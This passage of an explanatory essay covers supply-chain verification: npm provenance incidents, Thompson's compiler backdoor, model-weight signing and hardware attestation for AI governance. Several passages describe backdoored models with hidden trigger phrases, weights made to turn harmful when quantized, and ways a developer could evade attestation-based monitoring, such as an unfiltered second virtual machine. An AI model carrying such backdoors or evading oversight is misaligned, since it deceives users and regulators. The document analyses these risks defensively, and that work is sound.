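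The attackers tampered with the packages during the build, which level 2 isn't designed to prevent. The incident therefore isn't evidence that the build isolation required at level 3 doesn't work. But users can't tell the level from a valid signature. Someone has to check which builder is named in the record and whether that builder meets the requirements.

Even level 2 records can help investigators. Attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package, in December 2024. Nesbitt reports that the first malicious releases came through the project's own workflow and had valid attestations, but a later batch, uploaded with a leaked password-like token, had none. Investigators used this difference to tell the two sets of releases apart.

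### The Red Hat incident

On 1 June 2026, three weeks after the TanStack attack, malicious versions of packages from the software company Red Hat appeared on npm, again with valid provenance. This time the attackers started with a compromised account. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the account compromise to malware in a code editor extension and identifies 32 affected packages. Red Hat found no released product that contained a compromised version.

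The project required review for changes to its main branch, the official line of its source code. To avoid that review, the attackers used the account to create temporary branches, put their own release workflow on them, and published from there. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that npm accepted the uploads because trusted publishing checks only the repository and the workflow's filename by default. A project can also restrict which branch may publish, but BoostSecurity infers from the successful uploads that Red Hat's project hadn't done so.

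The provenance accurately named the temporary branch. One such branch had existed for about a second, and its name is still in Sigstore's public log. A user who required packages to be built from the main branch would have rejected the release, but the usual check has no reference value for the branch and confirms only that the record names the right repository.

A stricter comparison would not have helped in the TanStack case, because the repository, workflow and branch were all the expected ones. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a later compromise of another npm package with valid provenance.

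### What the build service cannot check

Trillian's distinction between a statement and a claim applies to both incidents. The signed statement, that a certain workflow had produced the package, was true. Users inferred from it the false claim that TanStack or Red Hat had meant to release that package. Nothing in the record supports this claim. The build service can log which workflow started, from which source, and which files came out, but it cannot test whether the code that ran during the build was what the producer intended.

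The unverified claim therefore enters when a user assumes that anything a genuine pipeline produces is the release the producer intended. Stronger signatures would not change this, because the attackers in both incidents had obtained the right to use the genuine signing process and did not need to forge anything.

Even if the build pipeline is uncompromised and the source code is exactly what the producer intended, the tools that compile it may add code that is not in the source.

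### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers often build a new version of a compiler with the previous one. In 1974, while examining the security of the Multics operating system, Paul Karger and Roger Schell noticed that an attacker could hide malicious code in a compiler so that it carried over into later versions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the problem famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

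Thompson modified a compiler to add a backdoor whenever it translated the Unix login program. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source could still find the routine that added the backdoor. He then added a second routine, which recognised when the compiler was translating its own source code and inserted both routines into the result. After building this version once, he could delete both routines from the source. The finished compiler would keep inserting them into each new version it built, even though no source code contained them.

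Thompson tried his corrupted compiler on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. Recompiling the compiler from clean source does not remove the corruption, because the corrupted compiler does the recompiling. The inspectors in the previous section had a similar problem when they compared one dummy warhead with another.

David Wheeler's answer was to use a second compiler, an idea he credits to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer and works out in detail in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code, T a compiler from elsewhere, and c(s, X) the result of compiling s with compiler X.

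1. Compile s with A and check that c(s, A) is identical to A. This confirms that A can reproduce itself, but a corrupted compiler can pass this step.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T). T translates in its own way, so B usually consists of different instructions from A. But B should behave as A is supposed to, because both come from s.
3. Compile s with B to get C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

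If A has not been tampered with, A and B do the same job in different ways, so they should produce identical files from the same source. If A instead contains Thompson's two routines, C will differ from A, and comparing them will expose the attack. This is because neither routine is in s, so T won't put them into B unless T has also been tampered with, and B then won't put them into C.

Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberately planted attack. Several attempts on GCC that should have succeeded failed before the method worked. Ordinary compiler defects can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

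A match depends on assumptions too. T may be slow or even malicious in other ways, but it must not insert the same hidden routines when it compiles s. The machine that makes the final comparison must also report the result accurately. Using an unrelated T makes a shared attack much less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an attacker could still corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Thompson also warned that an attacker could hide the same kind of trick in hardware microcode.

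The method establishes only that A corresponds to s. If somebody wrote a back door into s, A and C would both contain it and would still match.

### Do the remedies remove the entry point or move it?

Wheeler objected that having one trusted service compile everything for everyone "simply moves the best point of attack". The same concern applies to isolated builders, which are the most direct response to the TanStack attack. An SLSA level 3 platform would have kept the attackers' files out of the release build, but projects on GitHub currently reach level 3 by handing their build to a shared workflow, so users now rely on whoever controls that workflow. SLSA's analysis acknowledges that this moves the root of trust rather than removing it. Kettle runs the build inside a trusted execution environment, which moves the root of trust again, to the chip's maker. Arko and Asad still trust only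 the identity of the source code, not the intent behind it.

Isolation would have done little to protect Red Hat, because the attackers' workflow and code were already in the repository. An isolated builder would have run the workflow, built the code, and signed an accurate record of the build.

GitHub has also closed some of the routes attackers used. Since 18 June 2026, its standard tool for fetching source code has blocked common cases in which a privileged workflow would run an outsider's unreviewed code (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced eight days later that workflow runs which outsiders can trigger may no longer write to the main branch's shared cache. These changes make a repeat of the TanStack attack harder, but a build record still doesn't show whether the producer intended what ran.

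Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate track for source code, the stage before the build. Its attestations record who was involved in a change, whether the branch was protected and whether the required reviews took place. A user who demanded such records would have had grounds to reject the Red Hat packages, which came from unreviewed temporary branches. The records would not have helped with TanStack, where the maintainers' own merged changes were harmless and the malicious code came in through the cache. Even with these records, unverified claims can still enter through the reviewers. An attestation can show that two people approved a change, but not that they understood it, and a project with a single maintainer has no second person to review changes.

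Reproducible builds come closest to removing a claim altogether. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always give the same package, bit for bit, on separate machines. Anyone can then rebuild the package and compare hashes, which will differ if the original pipeline added something. This re-execution means users no longer have to take the build service's word for how it produced the package. In the TanStack case, a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious packages.

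Many builds are not reproducible. Arko and Asad list the usual causes, including compilers that insert the time of day, parallel steps that finish in varying order, and tools that record where files were stored on the disk. One such component anywhere in the chain makes the comparison with the published package unreliable. Someone also has to rebuild the package before users install it. The TanStack malware ran at installation, so a mismatch discovered an hour later would have come too late for anyone who had already installed the package.

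A rebuild also starts from the source named in the record. Anyone who rebuilt the Red Hat packages from the attackers' branch would probably have reproduced the malware and gotten matching hashes. Reproducibility lets others check that the build was honest, but they must still trust that the source was what the producer intended.

Independent rebuilders are organisations that build packages from source on their own machines and publish the results. According to SLSA's analysis, the TanStack cache poisoning would not have spread to them, because they don't share the original pipeline. A user who only installs a rebuilder's package moves the entry point for unverified claims from one builder to another. Comparing that package with the original gives more protection, because an attacker would have to corrupt both builds in the same way. If an attacker had a 1% chance of corrupting each build,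 and the two were fully independent, the chance of corrupting both would be 1 in 10,000. But two builders that use the same compiler are not fully independent, and Thompson's attack would affect both.

None of these remedies tests what the producer intended, which only the producer can say. npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a separate device. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases, although projects have to switch it on themselves. TanStack's maintainers would presumably have refused 84 releases they knew nothing about. But if hostile code had slipped into a release they expected, they could easily have approved it without inspecting the finished package.

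## Signed model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the model behaves. Developers distribute weights as ordinary files, so they can sign them much as they sign software packages. Users depend even more on knowing where the files came from than they do with software, because nobody can work out what a model will do by reading billions of weights, as a programmer can by reading a suspicious package's source code.

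The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a library for signing models in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the library's signature format as a standard.

### How OMS works

1. The signing software hashes every file in the model's folder. These include the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process.
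2. It lists each file's name and hash in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files. The developer can use an ordinary key or certificate, or sign through Sigstore, whose certificates last about ten minutes.
4. If the developer used Sigstore, the software also logs the signature publicly. The developer then publishes the manifest and signature in a small file next to the model, along with proof of any log entry.
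5. After downloading the model, the recipient's software checks that the signature came from the expected signer. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the last step by deleting one settings file from a signed model, which causes verification to fail. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because users could mix signed files that were never meant to go together.

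Signing even a large model takes a modest amount of time. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) signed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (about 2.3 terabytes) in 32 minutes on a powerful server. Hashing took nearly all of that time, and the signature itself took less than a second.

NVIDIA is the main user so far. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* describes signatures as an experimental feature. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs models when people upload them to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site.

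An earlier signing scheme on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, attracted few users. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes that Hugging Face also didn't publish the signers' keys. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the site's own "verified" label.

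### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that whoever controls a particular key or account signed these exact files. But anyone can sign any model. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user downloads IBM's Granite model and signs it from an unrelated account. Verification succeeds because the command names that account as the expected signer.

The recipient therefore has to know in advance whose signature to look for. NVIDIA's users download its certificate from NVIDIA's own server, and IBM's instructions rely on IBM's own login service to identify the signer. NVIDIA also shows a "Signed" badge on its catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The badge indicates that NVIDIA published these files, but not whether they match the ones Meta released.

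Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that a signature alone doesn't show how a developer produced a model or what the model does. Someone could train a model to write secure code except when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If the developer then signs the weights, every later signature check will pass.

The signature also protects users only if somebody checks it against the files that run. Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that this check is still manual. Kliukovkin works on KServe, an open-source platform that typically downloads a model whenever a server starts. He or she has proposed that KServe refuse to start a model whose signature is missing or wrong. The time hashing takes need not be an obstacle. In a test with a 140 GB file, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing afterwards added 53%.

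Even with that check, an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older model with a known flaw, because the same developer signed that one too. The server's policy therefore has to specify the model and version as well as the signer. Someone with access to the running system could also alter the files after the check. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how to verify a fresh download, while the copy that NVIDIA's server software runs gets a separate, automatic checksum.

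Many people run a quantized version of a model instead of the file its developer signed. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and someone other than the original developer often does it. The quantized file has a new hash, so the original signature no longer applies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None included enough information about how its files were made for an outsider to recreate them exactly from the full-precision weights.

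Linking a quantized file to its signed original is difficult mostly because records are missing. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files bit for bit after supplying two undocumented details. A signature on a quantized file would identify the signer, but showing that the file came from the signed original would require recreating it. Even an exact match wouldn't expose a developer who had designed the original weights to become harmful when quantized.

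Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its files, so they have nothing to hash. They have to take the provider's word that the model answering them is the signed one.

### When the developer signs

A signature protects the weights only from the moment of signing. The recipient has to trust everyone who could have changed them before then, so the time of signing determines where unverified claims enter.

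| Time of signing | Who signs | Who could change the weights first |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training pipeline, as it saves the model | The training job, under its own identity | Anyone who controls the training code, data, software libraries or machines |
| At the end of training | An engineer, using the saved files | The same people, plus the engineer and anyone who can write to the storage holding the files |
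| At publication | The publisher's release system or the model-sharing site | All of these people, plus those who fine-tune, compress or package the model, and anyone able to use the publisher's account |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing inside the pipeline, where saving a model could trigger the signature automatically. This leaves very little time for anyone to tamper with the saved files. Google, which helped build the library, says that users can then trust the model, provided the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised", but that condition is an unverified claim.

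The training process itself can be compromised. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite October 2024 news reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. An automatic signature would have covered the resulting weights like any others. An outside attacker who got into a training job could also sign with the job's identity, much as the TanStack attackers used a genuine release workflow.

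Model files may sit in storage for days or weeks after training before an engineer signs them. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. If the two manifests contain the same hashes, nobody changed the files in between.

Developers often change a model's weights after training. NVIDIA signs "just before publishing", after it has trained, optimised and packaged the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such transformation requires new hashes and a new signature. The hashes from the end of training will therefore differ from the published ones even when nothing is wrong, so comparing them can't distinguish a planned optimisation from sabotage. Someone would have to repeat the optimisation and check that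 it produces the published file.

Signing at upload exposes the model to the most people. The Kaggle prototype signs with the uploader's identity on the site, so someone who stole an account could probably get a valid signature in the victim's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, each of which might give a stranger access to an account. According to the 2023 study of the site, Hugging Face also let any organisation member with write access change any of the organisation's models.

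Sigstore's public log can expose some of these attacks. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises developers to watch the log for signatures in their name, and a company that finds one it didn't make can warn its users. But if an insider alters the weights before a scheduled signing, the log shows only the entry the company expected. Developers who sign with ordinary keys or certificates don't have to log anything.

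### A benchmark score in the manifest

In the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, a property claim could be an extra field in the signed statement, such as the percentage of a benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly (80%, for example). The format allowed such fields from the start, but in October 2025 Sigstore still described signed model cards (the fact sheets developers publish with their models) as a future plan.

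Signing the score prevents anyone from changing it unnoticed and ties it to the signer and a particular set of weights, so the developer can't later say it referred to another version. But the verification software checks only the signature and the file hashes, so it would accept a score of 80% from a developer who had never run the test.

The Coalition for Secure AI paper goes too far when it suggests that a signed score can assure consumers that the model performs above some threshold. Signing the score adds no evidence that it is accurate, and Meiklejohn and colleagues note that readers have to take model cards at face value because nothing stops a publisher from lying in them.

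Running the test again would expose an invented score, but it wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained the model on the answers, because the model would get 80% again. A customer could write 500 new questions of similar difficulty, but a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score between about 76.5% and 83.5% in 95% of such tests, so a small exaggeration would be almost impossible to prove.

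An accurate score can also mislead. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn that companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and overstate what the results show. If the signed statement gives only the score, the signer hasn't committed to any broader claim buyers might infer from it.

### Does the threat of distrust keep signers honest?

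Supporters of signing reply that a signature is useful even if it doesn't prove a claim, because it leaves evidence of who made the claim. Customers can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied, which gives a developer who wants to keep those customers a reason to tell the truth.

Suppose a false score would bring in an extra $1 million of sales, and exposure would cost the developer $10 million of later business. Lying pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. More generally, if G is the gain from lying, L the loss if exposed and q the chance of exposure, distrust deters a signer who cares only about money when

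q × L > G

The market for website certificates shows what makes such a threat credible. Certificate Transparency's public logs raise q, and browser makers can make L very large by refusing to trust a company that issues bad certificates. Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two issuers, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, from about 1 August 2025. Visitors to a site with one of these certificates would see a full-page warning, so few websites would want to buy them. The threat was real, though it had evidently not been enough to make the two companies meet Google's standards.

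Nobody has comparable power over model signers. Sigsum, a project that logs the use of signing keys, has applied Trillian's claimant model to publishers who sign a file's hash. It found no official body that would act on false claims, and the only deterrent it identified was damage to the publisher's reputation. A customer who discovers a false benchmark score has to persuade other customers one by one. This deterrent is probably strongest when a company with many repeat customers, such as NVIDIA, makes a claim that those customers can easily test.

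The risk of losing a reputation hardly deters someone who plans to sign only once, because they have almost no reputation to lose. OMS accepts keys and certificates that people make for themselves, and Sigstore accepts ordinary Google, GitHub and Microsoft accounts, so a dishonest developer can abandon one identity and start again with another. Customers can refuse models from unknown signers, but this also shuts out honest newcomers, and it doesn't protect against an established developer that is about to close or that stands to gain more from a single lie than its reputation is worth.

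When nobody can check the claim, q is close to zero and the deterrent also fails, however much the signer has to lose. One example is the claim "This model has no hidden trigger." A tester might stumble on the trigger, but it could be any of an enormous number of phrases, so the developer can reasonably expect that nobody will find it. Signed statements about secret training data pose a similar problem. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro et al., 2026) proposes a format for operators of computing systems to state how far outsiders could disprove claims about those systems. Customers could then give less weight to claims that are unlikely to be exposed if false.

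People can also distrust the wrong party. If a thief signs a malicious model from a stolen account, the account's owner takes the blame. A developer caught lying can also claim that a thief used their account.

Finally, exposure may come too late. Trillian suggests acting first and verifying later for low-stakes decisions, and demanding more checks in advance as the potential loss grows. A bank that installs a model with a hidden flaw can stop trusting the signer afterwards, but that won't recover money already lost.

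## Chips that report what software they run

Hardware attestation is meant to show a remote customer which model a server is running, which a signature on the model's weights doesn't do. As the server starts, its processor hashes the software being loaded, then signs the hashes with a key that the server's operator isn't supposed to have access to. The customer checks the signature and the hashes before sending any data.

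Companies adopted the technique mainly for privacy. WhatsApp, for instance, can summarise a user's unread messages with a model that runs on servers belonging to its owner, Meta. Meta puts the model inside trusted execution environments so that its own engineers can't read the messages. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that regulators could build on systems like this one. An auditor could request the same signed report that a user's phone does and confirm that every prompt passes through a safety filter, without reading anybody's chats.

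### From power-on to verdict

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes the process on servers with AMD processors.

1. During manufacture, AMD burns a unique secret into a small security processor inside the main one. The security processor combines this secret with the version numbers of the chip's firmware to make a signing key, so a firmware update also changes the key.
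2. Meta starts a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs inside a physical one. The security processor hashes the machine's firmware, the core of its operating system, its start-up commands and a small starter program. The result is the launch digest.
3. The starter program contains the expected hash of the next layer of software and checks that layer before loading it. The new layer then checks the application against a signed log entry.
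4. A user's phone connects and sends a random number. Software in the virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the security processor signs a report containing the launch digest and the firmware versions. The report also includes hashes that tie it to the new public key and the phone's random number.
5. The phone checks the signature with a certificate for that chip's key. An intermediate AMD key signed the certificate, and AMD's root key signed the certificate for the intermediate key. The WhatsApp app has a copy of the root key built in.
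6. The phone compares the firmware versions with minimum values in the app, and the software hashes with entries in a log run by the internet company Cloudflare. If everything matches, it sends the request, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can read it. Otherwise it refuses to connect.

Some other designs keep a running hash in a protected register. Before each new piece of software starts, the chip updates the register:

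r_new = H(r_old ‖ h)

Here h is the hash of the new software, r is the register's value, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The previous stage records a program's hash before handing over control, so a malicious program can't erase the record of itself.

### Adding the GPUs

Most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs, which the AMD report does not cover. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that the company gives each GPU its own identity by fusing a private signing key into it at manufacture. In Meta's system, the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values that Meta downloaded from NVIDIA. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down.

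The user's phone relies on software on the server to check the GPU. The phone verifies one virtual machine, which verifies a second, and the second runs the model and verifies the GPU. The phone's conclusion depends on two vendors, and a failure at either can make it false.

NVIDIA has gradually increased the number of GPUs that one system can cover.

| NVIDIA system | What one protected system can cover | Encrypted links between GPUs |
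|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), standard mode | One GPU | Does not apply |
| Hopper, multi-GPU mode | Eight GPUs and four switches | No |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Up to eight GPUs | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Yes |

The Hopper and Blackwell systems that NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list as supported use main processors from AMD or Intel. AMD protects virtual machines with SEV-SNP, and Intel with TDX. Vera Rubin uses NVIDIA's own processors, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend this protection across a whole rack. Mujtaba (2026), in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72*, reported deliveries to cloud companies in June.

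When NVIDIA ran a large language model on a Blackwell server, the protection reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload.

Combining the reports is harder. In a June talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed inconsistent implementations and gaps in policy standards among the open problems. They also described the need to bind separate components together so that nobody can substitute a part or relay a report from somewhere else. Without that binding, a genuine report from a GPU in another building would pass the signature check.

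A data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have 1,250 eight-GPU servers or about 139 Vera Rubin racks. A verifier checking one large training run would need evidence that hundreds of separately attested systems had worked on it together.

### Who controls the vendor's keys?

The certificate chain in Meta's system ends at AMD's root key, and the phone can't check how AMD uses that key. Anyone who controlled it could certify a signing key that exists only on a laptop, then use the signing key to sign reports describing any software they liked. Gloria Z points out that they could do this without the chip.

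Meta excludes this from its threat model because it would require collusion with the hardware vendors. That seems reasonable for chat summaries, since AMD has little to gain from helping Meta read people's messages. Ruling out collusion is a much bigger assumption between governments, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies. If China relied on their chips to check a US data centre, it would have to trust that the US government had not obtained a vendor's key or ordered the vendor to misuse it.

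One proposed fix is to require keys from several parties. Each chip might need certificates from both its vendor and an organisation in a rival country, so a forger would have to compromise both. But if the second organisation hasn't watched the chip being made or tested it afterwards, it is only repeating the vendor's claim when it signs. And if both private keys are in the same chip, someone who breaks into it may get both.

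A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns the tiny random differences between chips, which arise during manufacture, into a key unique to each chip. Nobody chooses the key, and the factory doesn't need to install or keep a copy. Gloria Z suggests this as a possible way to avoid having to trust the vendor about where keys come from.

The technique would make it harder to steal keys from a factory. But as with any key generated inside a chip, the verifier still relies on the manufacturer's certificate for the public key, and a dishonest manufacturer could sign a certificate for a key made outside the chip.

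### Is the chip built correctly?

A genuine key is useful only if the chip measures software correctly and keeps other programs out of the protected area. Customers generally can't examine the full design to check this, although the vendor can.

These chips sometimes have security flaws. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Someone who controlled a server could have loaded malicious microcode onto the processor running a protected virtual machine.

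A vendor can often issue a patch, but the verifier then has to know which chips have installed it. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits writes that WhatsApp's app originally accepted the version number that the firmware reported for itself, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. Trail of Bits found the flaw while auditing the system for Meta before launch. Meta changed the app to check the version against AMD's certificate for the chip, which the firmware can't forge.

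Open designs would let outsiders look for such flaws. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for the small part of a chip that acts as its root of trust, and some Chromebooks already contain an open design of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to use one of the two in a "guarantee processor", which would sit with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor all instructions and data going in or out. Ansari notes that this processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

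Publishing the design helps because rival governments could each have their own engineers study it. They would still have to establish that the factory built what the design shows. A factory could add a circuit that doesn't appear in the published files, just as Thompson's compiler produced a corrupted program from clean source code. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so inspectors could not check it the way they might check Kütt and Glaser's 1970s processor. Inspecting only the root of trust would be much easier, but the circuits that encrypt memory and isolate programs are spread through the rest of the chip, and their designs remain closed.

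### When the owner of the chip is the party being checked

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that affected Intel and AMD processors. With physical access to servers, they had obtained genuine attestation keys and produced valid but false reports. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs.

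Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (2025) by saying that the research did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Trail of Bits notes a similar limit in AMD's protection, whose threat model does not fully cover advanced physical attacks.

Intel's position makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about hackers and curious administrators. The cloud company has its own reasons to keep strangers away from the machines. Under an AI treaty, however, the prover is the company that owns the chips. It employs the guards, and it could work on a server in a private laboratory for months. Intel's threat model therefore excludes the party that the verifier worries about most.

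Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, the full report of the Trail of Bits audit, found that WhatsApp's app did not check whether an attestation report came from one of Meta's own machines. The app would have accepted a report signed with a key taken from a single suitable AMD chip anywhere in the world.

Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, so outsiders can look for a chip that shouldn't be there. The auditors rated the problem only partly resolved, and Meta plans a stronger cryptographic link in future designs. Such a list helps against keys stolen from machines that aren't on it, but not against an owner who extracts the key from a listed machine.

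For that, somebody has to protect the machines themselves. Hess and colleagues recommend that:

- security staff and outside reviewers inspect new hardware when it arrives, and security staff watch its installation;
- the staff then close each enclosure with tamper-evident seals whose serial numbers only they know;
- a switch cuts the power if anyone opens the enclosure, which erases the machine's authorisation key from memory;
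- authorisation certificates expire after about a day, and those for individual connections after about an hour.

These measures resemble the joint custody and seals that nuclear inspectors would use for a warhead, and they share the weakness of not covering the period before they begin. If the owner had sole access to the chip before the inspectors sealed the enclosure, it may already have the key. To rule this out, the inspectors would need to track the chip from the factory.

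*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post, proposes adding a signed statement about who has custody of a machine and whether it is protected from tampering. The post is right that vendors' attestations don't supply this information. But the new statement is only as reliable as the inspection it is based on, and under a treaty the verifier would probably want its own people to inspect the machine.

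Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. As with IAEA safeguards, it could be enough for inspectors to discover tampering afterwards. Detecting tampering is a more realistic goal than preventing it, but TEE.fail shows that a forged report can look exactly like a genuine one, so inspectors would have to find the evidence in the seal or the enclosure. Attestation would then reduce how much inspectors need to see inside a data centre, but they would still have to visit.

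### Where the reference values come from

NVIDIA supplies the reference values for its own GPUs. A verifier who relies on them trusts NVIDIA to have made a sound chip, to have certified the right keys and to know which firmware is safe.

The reference values for the software in the virtual machine come from Meta, the company that users are trying to check. Before releasing a new version, Meta sends its hash to Cloudflare. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log and signs it without examining what the software does, and the phone rejects any software that lacks such a signature.

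The log still makes cheating riskier. If Meta gave one user a special version that copies messages, that version's hash would have to appear in the log, where researchers could see it. The Trusted Computing Group says that a log stops an operator from hiding a malicious build but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

Outside researchers can inspect only part of what WhatsApp's log covers. Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers, but it may hold some back, typically for up to 90 days, when they contain security fixes that other companies haven't announced. It keeps the model weights and system prompts private, so outsiders can see only their hashes. The auditors also found that the virtual machine's software couldn't be reproduced from public source code, so researchers have to work with the finished program, which is much harder to understand.

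Relying on the log also takes some trust. Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders detect whether the operator has changed or removed old entries. Cloudflare's log for Meta is a simple list without a Merkle tree. According to the audit, the arrangement relies on a single honest party.

The two sides of a treaty could agree on the software first and use its hash as the reference value. Both would study the source code, build it separately and confirm that their hashes match. The verifier would then be checking the software itself instead of relying on the prover's statement. The developer would also have to show a rival government the software that runs its models, or at least enough of it to establish that the hidden parts can't break the rules.

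### What the measurement leaves out

A report covers only what the chip measured, even if the vendor is honest, nobody has tampered with the chip and the software is well studied. In February 2025, a team of six that included Hess and colleagues spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing WhatsApp's system. The team found 28 issues and rated eight as high-severity.

One flaw was that the virtual machine read a settings file from the physical computer it ran on after the security processor had calculated the launch digest. A Meta insider could have changed the settings so that the virtual machine loaded additional code, for example to record every message. The launch digest would have stayed the same, so the phone would have received a valid report and sent the messages.

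Another involved the tables an operating system uses to identify the devices attached to a computer. The physical computer supplied these tables, and the launch digest didn't include them either. False tables could have given a fake device access to memory that the system was supposed to protect, and the report would still have been valid.

Meta fixed the two problems differently. The software now treats the settings file as potentially hostile, so it restricts what the file may contain and rejects dangerous settings. For the tables, Meta added a check during start-up, and any tampering with them now changes the measurement. Trail of Bits recommends one of these two approaches for every piece of data that a protected system loads.

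The original reports also contained no random number from the phone to show that they were new, so someone who broke into a machine once could have saved its report and reused it indefinitely from a fake server. Meta fixed this by adding the number.

The audit also found that the virtual machines didn't verify the GPUs' reports, so another device could have impersonated a GPU. Meta later added the check it now describes.

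Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, which were all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits conducted the audit before launch and found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing. A second audit, by the security company NCC Group, found unnecessary network interfaces through which a compromised server could have extracted data, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

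The attestation reports showed no sign of these problems, which should worry a regulator. The auditors found the problems because they had the full source code and access to the machines. A verifier that received only signed reports, however many, would have found nothing wrong. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

Some gaps are harder to close by measuring more things. The measurement describes the software at launch, and NVIDIA says the check is typically a one-time event at start-up. If someone later exploits a bug in the operating system, the running software may no longer match its hash. Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to AI models, reduces a related problem by including in the launch measurement a configuration file and a program that enforces it before anything else runs. This ensures the machine starts with the right settings but doesn't remove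 bugs from the operating system.

A hash can also omit information because of how the software calculates it. Suppose a program joins a model's files and hashes the result without recording where each file ends. Two files containing "12" and "3" then give the same hash as two containing "1" and "23", even though the hash function is not broken. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme could let two significantly different models share a hash. WhatsApp's system had a minor flaw of this type, because the hashes for some private files did not preserve the files' structure.

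### The other workloads on the chip

Even if every check works and a developer's report is accurate, the report covers only one virtual machine. The developer also controls the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines on a server, and can use it to start a second one with a different model and no safety filter. The second machine won't appear in the first one's report. Software in the first machine can't detect it either, because the isolation that keeps each machine's data private also hides that machine from the others.

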